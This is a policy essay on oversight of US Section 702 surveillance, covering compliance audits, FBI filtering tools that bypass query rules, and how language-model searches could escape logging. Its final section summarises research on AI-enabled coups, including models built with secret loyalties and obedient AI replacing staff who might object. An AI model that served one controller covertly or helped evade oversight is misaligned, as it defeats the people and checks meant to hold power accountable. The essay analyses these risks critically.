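Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* quotes FBI Director Kash Patel, who cited the FISA Court when he told Congress that the Bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant" for the first time in its history. The figure probably comes from the court's March 2025 opinion. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the court relied on Justice Department reviews of 17 field divisions, in which 99.1 per cent of searches met the query standard. ODNI puts the rate of compliance with all the rules at 98.9 per cent.

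It may not have been a first, either, because the Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~98% Query Compliance Rate* had already put compliance with the query standard above 99 per cent for 2023.

Still, the improvement is large. Of the searches the Justice Department reviewed, about 9.4 per cent failed the query standard in 2021, 3.1 per cent in 2022, and less than 1 per cent in the year after the 2024 law. For searches labelled as being about U.S. persons, the latest rate doesn't depend on which searches were sampled, because reviewers read them all. These results are good evidence that most FBI agents now understand the rules and follow them.

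A sample's compliance rate is poor evidence about deliberate abuse. Twenty improper searches on a politician's staff would lower the rate for 9,089 searches by about 0.2 percentage points, the same as 20 typing errors would. If the reviewers believed the false reasons given for these searches, they would count the searches as compliant, and the rate wouldn't fall at all.

These high rates look better confirmed than they are because several respected bodies have cited them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the National Security Division's decisions about individual searches rather than judging the searches itself. The Board's staff took their rate for searches about U.S. persons from the inspector general, and the FISA Court also used the division's reviews. If the division's lawyers tend to miss a certain kind of lie, all of these figures contain the same mistake.

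The Justice Department and the FBI's auditors had both been reviewing every search labelled as being about a U.S. person since April 2024, before Patel became director, although he also said that this "continuous double audit" had begun during his tenure. A second review helps most when the reviewer has different information from the first. But both teams start from the FBI's logs, and the Justice Department's staff consult the FBI auditors' worksheet before they contact an agent, so both teams may well accept the same false reason for a search.

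## What happens to review when software does the searching?

Every audit described so far starts from a log entry created when somebody typed a search term and gave a reason for it. A language model can choose its own search terms, or rank people by what their messages mean without anyone naming them. The log may show that an analyst asked a question, but not how the software selected a particular American. The agencies don't appear to have confirmed that they use language models this way on Section 702 data. But they are adopting the models quickly, and the FISA Court has already approved some automated handling of the data that doesn't count as a query.

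### What the agencies have confirmed

The CIA has been the most open about its use of AI. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The projects included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Ellis said the CIA also plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysis software to help draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and pick out material for analysts to examine. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. These are programs that carry out tasks with many steps without needing an instruction for each one.

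It is unclear how much of the first AI report the software produced on its own. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, but in Defense One's account, Ellis claimed only that the CIA had used AI to generate it. A person may still have chosen the subject and sources, or checked the result.

The CIA is also bringing its data together. In a June speech, its director described a "data sprint" to standardise the agency's data and integrate its holdings, and said the CIA couldn't wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*).

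The trade publication ExecutiveBiz (2026) reports that the NSA is exploring AI for triage, which means sorting material to decide what analysts should read first. It also reports that the agency plans a new AI centre, which should be fully running in January 2027. The remark about triage came from the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, so it doesn't show what analysts of intercepted messages use. The Defense Intelligence Agency is connecting its ChatDIA tool to other applications and plans to build agents.

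Commercial models have reached classified networks too. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how Anthropic's Claude models gained clearance to handle classified information after a Defense Department contract in July 2025, and then spread through the defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the CIA wants several suppliers anyway.

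In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump told agencies to make the most advanced AI models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He also rescinded the Biden administration's AI memorandum and ordered a replacement policy on AI governance within 90 days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. That is a little harsh, because the new memorandum requires testing and makes agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' privacy. But its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and the memorandum gives courts, inspectors general and Congress no new role in checking the systems.

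Less is public about Britain. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and help find key information in large amounts of data, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. The campaign group concludes from leaks, procurement notices and official statements that intelligence agencies are probably also using AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also cites an extra £330 million over four years for the government's national security investment fund, but that shows an interest in such tools rather than their use on intercepted messages.

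The link to Section 702 is also an inference. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* says the NSA and CIA probably use language models to process the data, because the unredacted parts of court opinions describe tools that resemble a modern search engine. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center writes in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that if the FISA Court has considered the question, its analysis remains classified.

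### How a model finds someone without a name

A traditional search engine uses an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the documents containing each term. An analyst who searches for an Ohio sales manager's email address gets the messages that contain it.

A search engine with a language model also indexes documents by meaning. The model converts each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that documents about similar things get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the model converts it into a vector too, and the system retrieves and ranks the documents whose vectors are closest. A search for missile components can turn up a message about "the parts we discussed" even if the message never mentions missiles.

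*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* compares this to a classified CIA tool that the FISA Court approved in 2024. The tool mines Section 702 data as it arrives but returns nothing until an analyst runs a query and chooses to use the tool. If the comparison is right, software has already analysed the manager's message before anyone takes an interest in him.

Suppose an FBI agent learns from a customs record that the Ohio firm has shipped parts to the Dubai trader. She writes this down as her reason, searches for the manager's address, and reads the 40 messages that come back. Now suppose an analyst instead asks a model which people in the United States may be helping the trader's network. The model scans the whole store, scores everyone who has written to the network, and shows the analyst a list of 20 names, with the manager fourth, and a one-page summary of their messages.

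| | Agent types the manager's address | Model scans the store |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a query | The search for his address | Probably the analyst's question, and possibly each search the model runs to answer it |
| What the system logs | The agent, the time, the address and the reason | The analyst, the time, the question and the reason; the model's own searches and scores only if engineers built the system to save them |
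| Who gives the reason | The agent, before she sees a message | The analyst, for asking about the network; nobody, for singling out the manager |
| What a reviewer could reconstruct | Whose messages the agent wanted and why, but not what she noticed in them | That someone asked about the network, but perhaps not why the manager came fourth or which messages the summary left out |

The biggest loss is that nobody has to give a reason for searching a particular person's messages. When the agent types an address, a reviewer can check whether the customs record justified reading this man's mail. When the model scans messages, all the evidence against him comes from the messages themselves. A reviewer can check that the network was a proper subject for intelligence work, which it plainly was, but nobody had to show a fact about any of the 20 people before the analyst read about them.

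Models could also weaken other safeguards that rely on written reasons. Patel explains that agencies must normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of these justifications, and an official would be unlikely to consider each one.

### Does a prompt count as a query?

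Agency rules that follow the wording of the statute define a query as the use of "one or more terms to retrieve" unminimised (raw) contents or noncontents (metadata) from the Section 702 collection. The definition does not require a person to do the searching.

In 2023 the NSA excluded "processing" from its definition of a query, which let it process data without following its rules for queries, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Processing includes any action a machine starts to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. The exclusion ends when the software presents information to a person, or uses it for an investigation, analysis or prevention without a person looking. According to the FISA Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the NSA's 2025 querying procedures matched ones the court had already approved, so the exclusion probably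 still applied that year.

The FISA Court accepted the exclusion because, in its view, the threat to privacy arises when information about someone comes out of the database or has some effect. It made no difference to the court whether a person or an algorithm inspects the information. The court gave the example of software that automatically adds an American to a no-fly list, which would harm that person even if no official had read the information. But it found little intrusion in an NSA system that automatically sorts raw collection into smaller datasets, because analysts still had to run a query to see anything. It applied the same reasoning to the CIA tool, which ODNI (2024) describes as processing information "in a manner that does not involve a query".

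A prompt that brings back raw messages is therefore almost certainly a query. Its words serve as search terms, even if software turns them into numbers, and a person reads the result. The extra protection for Americans has a more serious gap. The FBI requires a written factual basis before a search that uses "a United States person query term", and the full audit of searches about Americans depends on the same label. The analyst's question about the trader's network identifies no specific American, so it would probably avoid both safeguards, although its purpose was to find people in the United States. Patel gives the example of someone asking a model who is organising a protest. The model can single out a person who never used the word "protest", even though nobody typed that person's name.

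Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* (2026) argues that AI tools could make Congress's long debate about warrants for individual queries outdated. The campaign group has a point if a warrant rule depends on the search term. But a rule that required approval before the system displayed an American's messages would still apply when an analyst used a prompt.

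Follow-up questions are harder to classify. The FBI's querying procedures (2024) don't count sorting the results of an earlier query as a new query, nor some examination or manipulation of documents "by technical means". An agent might search for the trader, who is a foreigner, and then ask a model to summarise everything the manager wrote in the results. If the exclusion covers that summary, it isn't a new query, and it would raise the same problem as the filtering tools the court objected to in March 2026.

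Automated ranking falls partly within the definition. Software that scores people overnight without anyone seeing the scores is labelling and organising data, which counts as processing under the NSA's rules. Once it shows an analyst the top 20, the exclusion for processing no longer applies. But the ranking is a query only if someone used terms to retrieve contents or noncontents. A standing instruction to look for procurement networks might count as terms. A government lawyer could still argue that a score is something the software produced about a person, not part of what the agency collected. The court's concern with disclosure suggests that it would reject this argument, but it hasn't said so in public.

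An AI agent's chain of searches could be counted as one query or many. If each search is a query, each needs its own reason, and a task with 200 searches produces 200 log entries. If the whole chain is one query, the log may contain only the analyst's opening request. The choice could make the published statistics meaningless. An agent that searched for 200 different Americans in each task would match the FBI's entire count for 2025 in 37 tasks.

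*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reads the court's decisions as effectively requiring a human to start and justify every query. An analyst must give a fact-based reason before searching the database, and the paper argues that current AI systems probably can't give such a reason without first looking at the protected data. That seems too optimistic technically, because a model with access to the FBI's case file could draft a reason from the customs record without opening any intercepted messages. Responsibility is a stronger argument for requiring a human, because the Bureau can discipline an agent who gives a false reason, and a prosecutor can charge one.

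Drawing on work by the law professor Orin Kerr, the note also proposes a test under which an automated action deserves legal scrutiny if it makes private information observable outside the system. This test fits the court's decisions and correctly classifies the no-fly list as an intrusion, but it is less useful for judging a ranking. The analyst can see the 20 names, but whether the list is fair depends on how the model treated thousands of people who aren't on it, and a reviewer can't see that unless the system saves it.

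### Many small searches, one profile

Suppose that over several months, analysts and their software search for the manager's travel to Dubai, his debts to a foreign bank, his calls to a relative abroad, and a foreign clinic's messages to him. Each search may have a plausible link to the missile case. Together, the results amount to a file on his finances, family and health, though nobody decided to compile one. A reviewer who approves each search separately may never see that the file exists.

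Random sampling is especially bad at finding patterns across related searches. If ten related searches lie among a million, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of containing any of them and about a 0.04 per cent chance of containing two or more. Reviewers who read the full log could do better by grouping entries about the same person. This works when agents type the person's name or address, but not when the searches match on meaning, because the entries may then have no identifier in common.

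American judges disagree about whether the law should treat such searches separately. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that each search for an American's information must itself be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and suggested that it might require a warrant. The judges were concerned about the scale of the collection and cited two Supreme Court decisions, *Riley v. California* on mobile phones and *Carpenter v. United States* on phone location records, which gave digital data extra protection because large amounts of it can reveal so much about a person's life. The FISA Court disagreed in 2024, holding that a search of Section 702 data isn't a separate constitutional event and that the programme's rules on targeting, searching and deletion together give Americans enough protection.

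*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISA Court, arguing that a phone may contain almost everything about its owner, whereas Section 702 captures only an American's contacts with foreign intelligence targets. This reply is fair if an analyst searches Section 702 data alone, but weaker once software can combine the results with purchased location records or material collected under Executive Order 12333. Patel points out that the FBI has no specific rules for searching that material for Americans, only a general requirement of a "valid purpose". A profile could therefore draw on several sources while the Section 702 log recorded only a small, unremarkable part of it.

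Patel warns that a model could also defeat masking by comparing several reports to work out who "named U.S. person #1" is, without the recorded request that an analyst would have to make. She bases this on re-identification studies discussed in her earlier article about purchased data and cites no test on masked intelligence reports, so the success rate is unknown. But an identity that a model inferred wouldn't appear among the 14,174 requests that ODNI counted in 2025.

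### Why software might make review easier

Most of these objections compare a badly recorded machine with a well-recorded human, but human searches also leave large gaps in the record. The agent who read 40 of the manager's messages left one log entry. That entry doesn't show which messages influenced her, what she told a colleague over lunch, or whether she recognised a neighbour's name. Software can save every search it runs, every message it retrieves and every draft it produces, without relying on anyone to remember.

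Software can also apply simple rules to every search. It can block a batch search that has no lawyer's approval, or compare the terms an agent types with the terms a lawyer approved. A program could probably have caught many of the typing errors and missing limits behind most of the failures in the Justice Department's full review. Reviewers could also give the system a thousand improper requests and count how many it blocked, a test they could hardly run on a human analyst.

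The privacy argument is the most important one. If six messages out of 500 matter to an investigation, an analyst without software may read all 500 to find them. Good software could find the six and leave the other 494 unread. The FISA Court accepted a version of this argument in 2023. It found that automated processing might increase privacy, partly because the NSA's smaller datasets were less likely to contain information about Americans than the collection they came from. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, most legal scholars now think that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by itself.

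This case is strong for honest mistakes and for searches that people would have run anyway. It is weaker for the total amount of intrusion, because people usually run more searches when each one takes less work. Ellis himself expects teams of agents to increase the speed and scale of the CIA's work. If analysts read a tenth as many messages per question but ask twenty times as many questions, they read twice as many messages overall.

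Consistency can also spread a mistake. One analyst's misunderstanding tripled the FBI's violation rate for six months. The same error in a shared tool would affect everyone who used it, although it would be easier to find and correct than hundreds of separate human errors. Analysts can also lie in a prompt as easily as they can on a form.

### What the log would have to contain

The case for automation depends on records that an agency must choose to keep. If the agency logged only the analyst's question, reviewers would be worse off than they are now. The records below would let them follow the model's scan from the question to the summary.

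| Record | What a reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|
| The user, the reason, the full prompt and any standing instructions to the model | Whether the request matched its stated purpose |
| The model's version and settings | Which system produced the result, and whether others have the same fault |
| Every search the model ran and every database it could reach | Whether it searched for Americans whom no analyst had named |
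| The messages it retrieved and the scores it gave people | Why the manager was fourth, and whether the evidence supported that |
| The first answer, later edits and everyone who received it | Whether a mistake or an unmasked name spread to other reports |

Reviewers mainly need to know which messages the system retrieved and which of those it used in the answer. They would also want the scores of some people just below the cut-off, to see whether small changes in wording would have put different Americans in front of the analyst. A complete list of the data the model processed would be less useful. A search by meaning can compare the question with every message in the store, so the list might contain everything.

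The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. Patel notes that even the companies that build the models have no reliable way to check a model's reasoning as it runs. If a reviewer asks why the manager ranked fourth, the model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it calculated the score. The reviewer can at least check that explanation against the messages and scores.

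She also doubts that language models can meet the intelligence agencies' sourcing standards, which require that readers of a finished report be able to find and check its sources. Her objection is strongest when a model answers from its training data, because nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular document. It is weaker when the software first retrieves messages and cites them. A reviewer can then open those messages and see whether they support the claim, but can't tell from the citations whether the summary left out a message that would have cleared the manager.

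Detailed records would create new problems. If an agent runs 200 searches and retrieves 50 messages in each, one question produces 10,000 items to check, and reviewers would need to sample them or use software themselves. The log would also contain a lot of information about Americans. If the agency deletes the log along with the raw messages, later reviewers lose the evidence, but if it keeps the log longer, it also keeps information that the law meant to remove.

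Reviewers can't fill the gaps by repeating the search either. A model may give materially different answers to the same question, so a second run might rank the manager first or leave him out. The agency may also have replaced the model before the review, since an audit can come up to 180 days after a search and the President has told agencies to bring in the most advanced models rapidly. Unless the agency has kept the old model, reviewers can study the list that model produced but can't test how it treats other people.

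## How long do overseers take to learn that a system has changed?

Reviewers can ask an agency to keep its old model only if they know that a new one is replacing it. In the cases that have become public, courts and inspectors learned important facts about a system months or years late, usually because someone in government told them. One reason for the delay is how legislators write surveillance law.

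### Why surveillance laws don't name the software

A technology-neutral statute regulates an activity without naming the technical means of doing it. A law against reading other people's messages, for example, would cover email without being rewritten, unlike a law against steaming open envelopes.

In the original FISA of 1978, Congress defined electronic surveillance partly by whether a message travelled by wire or radio and where the government intercepted it. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2026) explains that once American companies carried foreigners' email, this definition meant the government needed an individual court order to collect it from those companies. Officials asked Congress to "modernize" the law in 2007, and Congress passed Section 702 a year later. Officials also wanted the change because journalists had exposed a secret programme that broke the old rules, and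 the FISA Court had balked at approving it.

Because the wording is neutral, Congress hasn't had to repeat this exercise for every new tool. Legislators can write public rules for secret techniques, and an agency can't escape a rule just by calling a search something else. The querying rules that Congress tightened in April 2024 covered an FBI tool that Justice Department reviewers reportedly didn't discover until August.

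The drawback is that somebody has to decide whether a new function counts as the regulated activity. The engineer who builds it decides first, perhaps without noticing a legal question, followed by the agency's lawyers and then the court, if it hears about the function at all. The Justice Department must report violations to the FISA Court, but if everyone involved believes that a new menu doesn't run a query, the department will see no violation to report.

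EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) summarises an inspector general's finding that the FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department's National Security Division often disagreed over basic terms in FISA. Poor communication between them also substantially delayed the reporting of violations to the court.

### The filtering tools

Suppose an FBI agent searched for the Dubai trader, which didn't trigger the extra rules for searches about Americans. The FBI's "advanced filter function" then let her open a menu of the people in contact with him, see how often each one appeared, select the Ohio sales manager, and read his messages. If she had typed the manager's address into the search box, she would have had to explain why and get approval.

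The public record doesn't give the tool's launch date. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) says the Justice Department learned of the tool in August 2024. On 17 September, the FISA Court described it in a footnote and ordered the government to report whether the tool ran queries.

The department answered on 7 February 2025, according to the FISA Court's March 2025 opinion. The software did more than sort earlier results, because it searched the raw data for a person's account when an agent selected that person. The FBI switched the tool off on the department's instructions and confirmed this to the court in a letter of 10 March. The department couldn't tell whether agents' past searches had followed the rules, because it had no access to the historical data and was still finding out what records the FBI had kept.

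ODNI (2025) released the opinion on 12 September 2025, 178 days after the court issued it and two days before the legal deadline.

What happened next is much less certain, because the court's 2026 opinion is still classified and the public accounts rely on leaks, talking points and senators' statements. These accounts differ slightly about the FBI's tool. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian report based on WIRED's coverage, says the FBI turned the old filter back on after making changes that the Justice Department approved. The Brennan Center, relying on the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, describes a second, similar filter at the FBI and says the NSA and CIA reportedly used such tools too.

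A FISA Court judge approved another year of surveillance on 17 March 2026 but objected to the filters in the same ruling. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* attributes the renewal to two people familiar with the matter, but the objection to only one of them. The *New York Times* reported that the judge also ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, because narrowing the results to one American's messages turns a search for a foreigner into a search for that American. Nextgov/FCW couldn't confirm that report.

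The government had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problems. The *New York Times* later reported that the Justice Department was appealing, but no outcome is public, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

On 30 April, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the ruling to be released within 15 days, according to The American Prospect. Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, wrote in July that he expected to release it before the statutory deadline of 13 September, but it was not published by then. On 26 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the ruling and the names of the officials responsible for the delay. EPIC sued ODNI for the opinion on 24 November, 72 days after the deadline.

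The government describes the ruling in milder terms than its critics do. According to the government's talking points, the court found that the "proposed approach" for certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and officials were working to understand how the order would affect operations. Wyden refers to "major compliance problems". The phrase "proposed approach" suggests that the judge faulted a plan, whereas the Brennan Center describes violations that were already happening. Both accounts could be true, and only the court's opinion would resolve the question.

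Eight days after the ruling, ODNI published the fact sheet with the FBI's 98.9 per cent compliance rate. The rate covers only searches that the FBI itself identified as being about U.S. persons, so it could be accurate and still leave out every search made through a filter. Demand Progress' *Intelligence Court Finds Failures to Follow FISA Rules* (2026) says the government kept no audit trail for these searches. The public evidence does not establish this, at least for the first FBI tool, because the department was still checking which records existed.

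A filter can protect privacy by leaving irrelevant messages unread. But the rules for searches about Americans exist because the agent singles out a particular person, and she singles out the sales manager whether she types his address or picks it from a menu. An agency could keep the filter and still require a reason and a log entry when an agent selects an American.

### Earlier failures at the NSA and MI5

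The NSA collects some messages from the internet's main cables. It can capture several emails bundled together, for instance when a webmail service sends the contents of an inbox all at once. If one message in the bundle contained a target's address, the NSA took the whole bundle, which sometimes included emails between people inside the United States.

The NSA was already collecting bundles of messages when the FISA Court first approved Section 702 rules in September 2008, but the judges believed that it collected only individual messages. The government corrected them on 2 May 2011. From a sample of about 50,000 items, the court estimated that between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year contained at least one wholly domestic message. That was a small share of the more than 250 million internet communications the NSA collected each year, but Judge John Bates found it enough to rule on 3 October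 that the agency's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

On 30 November 2011, Bates approved stricter rules that barred analysts from searching this cable data for Americans. In October 2016, the government told the court that analysts had been breaking the ban. The Justice Department was still fighting a lawsuit for the 2011 opinion in June 2013, according to Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013). The public couldn't read the opinion until that August, when the government released it after Edward Snowden's leaks.

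In Britain, MI5 held intercepted communications in computer systems where it couldn't ensure that staff followed the legal limits on copying, keeping and deleting them. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International brought a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. The tribunal ruled on 30 January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. It also found that there were serious failings at senior levels of MI5 and that the Home Office should have made further enquiries from December 2016.

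MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner about the problem in February 2019. In April, he decided that its proposed remedies were good enough for his office to keep approving warrants. Until then, the people approving MI5's warrants had relied on assurances about how it handled the data. Britain puts judges and inspectors in one office, but that didn't help much while neither group knew what was happening on MI5's computers. The tribunal refused to cancel the old warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

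### How long each case took

Two other American cases help to show what causes the delay. In November 2020, a coding error in an update to an FBI system stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The Bureau wrongly kept 72,391,011 items from several kinds of FISA collection. Staff opened 130,514 of them after they should have been deleted, and information from them was disseminated 193 times. In the second case, the NSA moved its compliance reports to a new system on 27 August 2024. Late notices about targets who turned out to be Americans, or who might be inside the United States, rose from 63 in the previous three months to 889 in the next three.

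In the table, "disclosure" means the date a court or outside commissioner learned of the problem, even if people in the Justice Department knew earlier.

| Case | Start | Disclosure | Correction | Start to disclosure | Disclosure to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA bundles | Before September 2008 | May 2011 | New rules, November 2011 | At least 32 months | 7 months |
| MI5 data storage | Late 2014 | February 2019 | Remedies accepted, April 2019 | Just over 4 years | 2 months |
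| FBI deletion error | November 2020 | By September 2024 | Nearly all items deleted by December 2024 | Up to 46 months | At least 3 months |
| First FBI filter | Not public | By September 2024 | Switched off by March 2025 | Unknown | About 6 months |
| Later filters at the FBI, NSA and CIA | Not public | By March 2026 | None made public | Unknown | More than 8 months so far |
| NSA reporting system | August 2024 | November 2024 | Unresolved in March 2025 | 12 weeks | At least 4 months |

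These are only the failures that were discovered, so the typical delay could be longer. Some are also counted as corrected once a plan was accepted, though the computer system may not have been repaired by then.

Still, where both intervals are known, most of the delay came before disclosure. Once the FISA Court or the Commissioner knew about the bundles, the storage failures and the first filter, each was at least partly corrected within seven months. The quickest known disclosure came when a change disrupted reports that overseers were already expecting, whereas no one outside the FBI was expecting a notice when it failed to delete an email.

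The two oldest cases, the NSA's bundles and MI5's storage problems, lasted for years, and people inside the agencies knew how the systems worked or had been warned about them. Fast software releases don't explain these cases either. A faster court would have made little difference because it wouldn't have known what to look at.

### Yearly approval and monthly releases

The FISA Court approved the Section 702 rules on 18 March 2025 and again on 17 March 2026. If changes came evenly through the year and the judges noticed each one at the next yearly approval, they would learn of a change after about six months on average and about a year at most. Discovery took several times that long in the NSA and MI5 cases. The judges examine written procedures, and an engineer can change the software without changing the procedures.

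The yearly cycle of court approval will matter more if agencies change their systems faster. An intelligence system updated every month, as Windows is, would go through 12 versions for each approval. In January 2026 the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, set a goal of being able to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. By the next yearly hearing, a model the court had examined could have several successors, and each might rank the same messages differently.

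Most updates, such as a security patch or a larger font, won't raise a legal question for a judge. But important changes can look just as routine, like the FBI update that disabled automatic deletion.

A system can also start behaving differently when the agency hasn't changed anything. An automatic FBI alert that marked items as empty sometimes marked chats that contained messages, because the companies carrying the chats had changed their technical formats. As a result, the FBI could keep those chats for too long. The Bureau switched the alert off in October 2024, but it couldn't tell which existing markings had come from automated alerts. A duty to report new software releases would not have revealed this problem, but regular tests with sample chats might have.

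### Ways to shorten the delay

Goitein told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine "query" to include any search meant to find or open Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". This broader definition would cover the reported filters and leave agency lawyers less room to argue, but those lawyers would still be the first to decide how it applies to each new tool.

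Requiring notice before deployment would address that problem directly, because an agency would have to tell the court about a relevant change before using it, even if its lawyers believed the change was legal. The FISA Court already requires this in a few cases. Its March 2025 order requires the government to report before it changes certain practices for sharing Section 702 information with an Interpol database of child abuse material. The government must also report promptly if the NSA changes its rule that a human analyst reviews Section 702 information before the agency disseminates it. That requirement could become important as agencies automate more of their intelligence reporting.

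The filtering case shows how narrow promises can fail. When the FBI switched off its first filter, it promised that if it decided to turn the tool back on, it would notify the court and explain how it would follow the rules. Because the promise covered only that tool, the FBI might not have had to tell the court anything if it later used a second filter instead. Whether the FBI notified the court isn't public. A broader duty would apply to any change that affects whose messages an analyst can find, how long the agency keeps them, or what the log records.

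Britain already imposes a similar duty on companies. Under a 2024 law, ministers can order telephone and internet companies to give notice before making certain changes that could reduce the government's access to data. An intelligence agency would presumably find giving such notice burdensome too, but it would struggle to argue that doing so is impossible.

The main drawback is the number of notices. If agencies had to report every software release, a small court staff would receive hundreds and might miss the few that mattered. If agencies reported only relevant changes, their engineers and lawyers would again decide what was relevant. Overseers could reduce this risk by getting the complete list of releases and examining some that agencies hadn't reported. Each notice would also need to describe plainly what the change lets an analyst do, since a judge can't learn much from a version number.

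A stricter rule would make the agency wait for approval of major changes. In one case, approval took 60 days. After Congress rewrote the querying rules in 2024, the government submitted new procedures on 19 July and the FISA Court approved them on 17 September. ODNI says the court appointed outside advisers only four days after the filing. Two months is a tolerable wait for a new way to search Americans' messages, but too long for an urgent repair. The agency would therefore need an exception that let it make urgent repairs first and report them within days.

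Late review also hurts the agencies. The court had questioned an NSA system that automatically searches Section 702 data using addresses and other identifiers chosen for surveillance under Executive Order 12333. In October 2024, the government replied that suspending it would significantly degrade the NSA's intelligence. In March 2025, the court still wasn't fully persuaded that the searches met the legal standard, but it approved the yearly rules and asked for more information. Stopping a function is much harder once analysts rely on it, so the NSA would have lost less if the court had objected before the system went into use.

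The Netherlands has moved towards continuous supervision. A temporary law in force since July 2024 covers, among other matters, investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. For some operations, it replaces parts of the prior approval process with supervision while the work is under way. The Dutch supervisory committee, the CTIVD, can order the agencies to stop an operation or delete data, though the responsible ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. The committee can therefore respond when an operation changes, without waiting for a yearly renewal.

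The Dutch agencies accepted more interference in return for fewer approvals in advance. That is a worse bargain if the supervisor has too few technical staff, because an operation may then go ahead without a proper check at either stage. Supervisors who work alongside an agency every day may also start to share its view of what is normal. Continuous access helps only if supervisors can inspect the systems themselves. The Justice Department gets logs from the FBI every week, but however often they arrive, they would not reveal a filter that writes nothing to the log.

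Congress took a small step toward faster oversight in 2024. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, it told ODNI to report on technology for monitoring compliance in the FBI's Section 702 systems in near real time. Such monitoring would need to cover the menus and automatic functions as well as the search box, or it would have the same gap.

Expiry dates give overseers a different kind of leverage, because an agency that needs renewal has a reason to answer questions. The senators requested the March ruling during a fight over extending Section 702. But the threat of expiry has been weak in 2026. The court's approval kept collection going after the statute lapsed, and the administration has been able to seek renewal while the ruling stays secret. A complete stop to collection can also be too broad, since it would end lawful surveillance of the Dubai trader because of a dispute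 over one menu.

A shorter expiry date for the disputed function would be more precise. The court could approve the yearly rules but let the agencies use a filter for only 90 days, unless they showed that the filter recorded every selection of an American and the reason for it. If the engineers missed the deadline, analysts might lose a useful tool, but they would still have the ordinary search box, with its approvals and log.

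## Does automation remove the employees who might object?

Courts and inspectors usually learned from someone inside government that a surveillance system had changed. When surveillance needs many employees, any of them might refuse an order, resign over it or report it, and a ruler who expects this has a reason not to give the order. This restraint, the insider check, may weaken if software takes over the employees' work, even if the law stays the same.

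### From many employees to few

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, makes this argument most fully, though it is mainly about seizures of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. Once AI systems can do their jobs, he needs far fewer people to cooperate. The systems could also be more obedient than any staff, if whoever controls them trains them to serve one leader. Davidson and his colleagues also warn that a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, and that a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

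Applied to surveillance, the argument has four steps:

1. Watching a large population takes many workers.
2. Each worker can refuse, resign or report.
3. Software can do most of the work.
4. So a government can watch just as many people with far fewer chances that somebody objects.

East Germany is the usual evidence for the first step. According to the historian Jens Gieseke, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989. That was roughly one for every 180 of the country's some 16 million people, not counting the Stasi's many informants. An American agency with the same ratio would employ about 1.9 million people.

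Part of the third step happened long ago, when computers took over collecting messages. People still had to translate them, read them and decide which mattered. Language models can now do some of that work, and the CIA already uses AI for translation.

The size of the effect depends on the second step. Suppose each person who knows about an improper programme has one chance in 1,000 of exposing it in a given year. If 3,000 people know, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 95 per cent. If 100 know, it is about 10 per cent. This calculation applies the earlier sampling formula to employees instead of search records. It assumes that people decide independently, which they don't, because agencies hire people who believe in the work, and an employee whose colleagues all seem untroubled may conclude that there is nothing to report.

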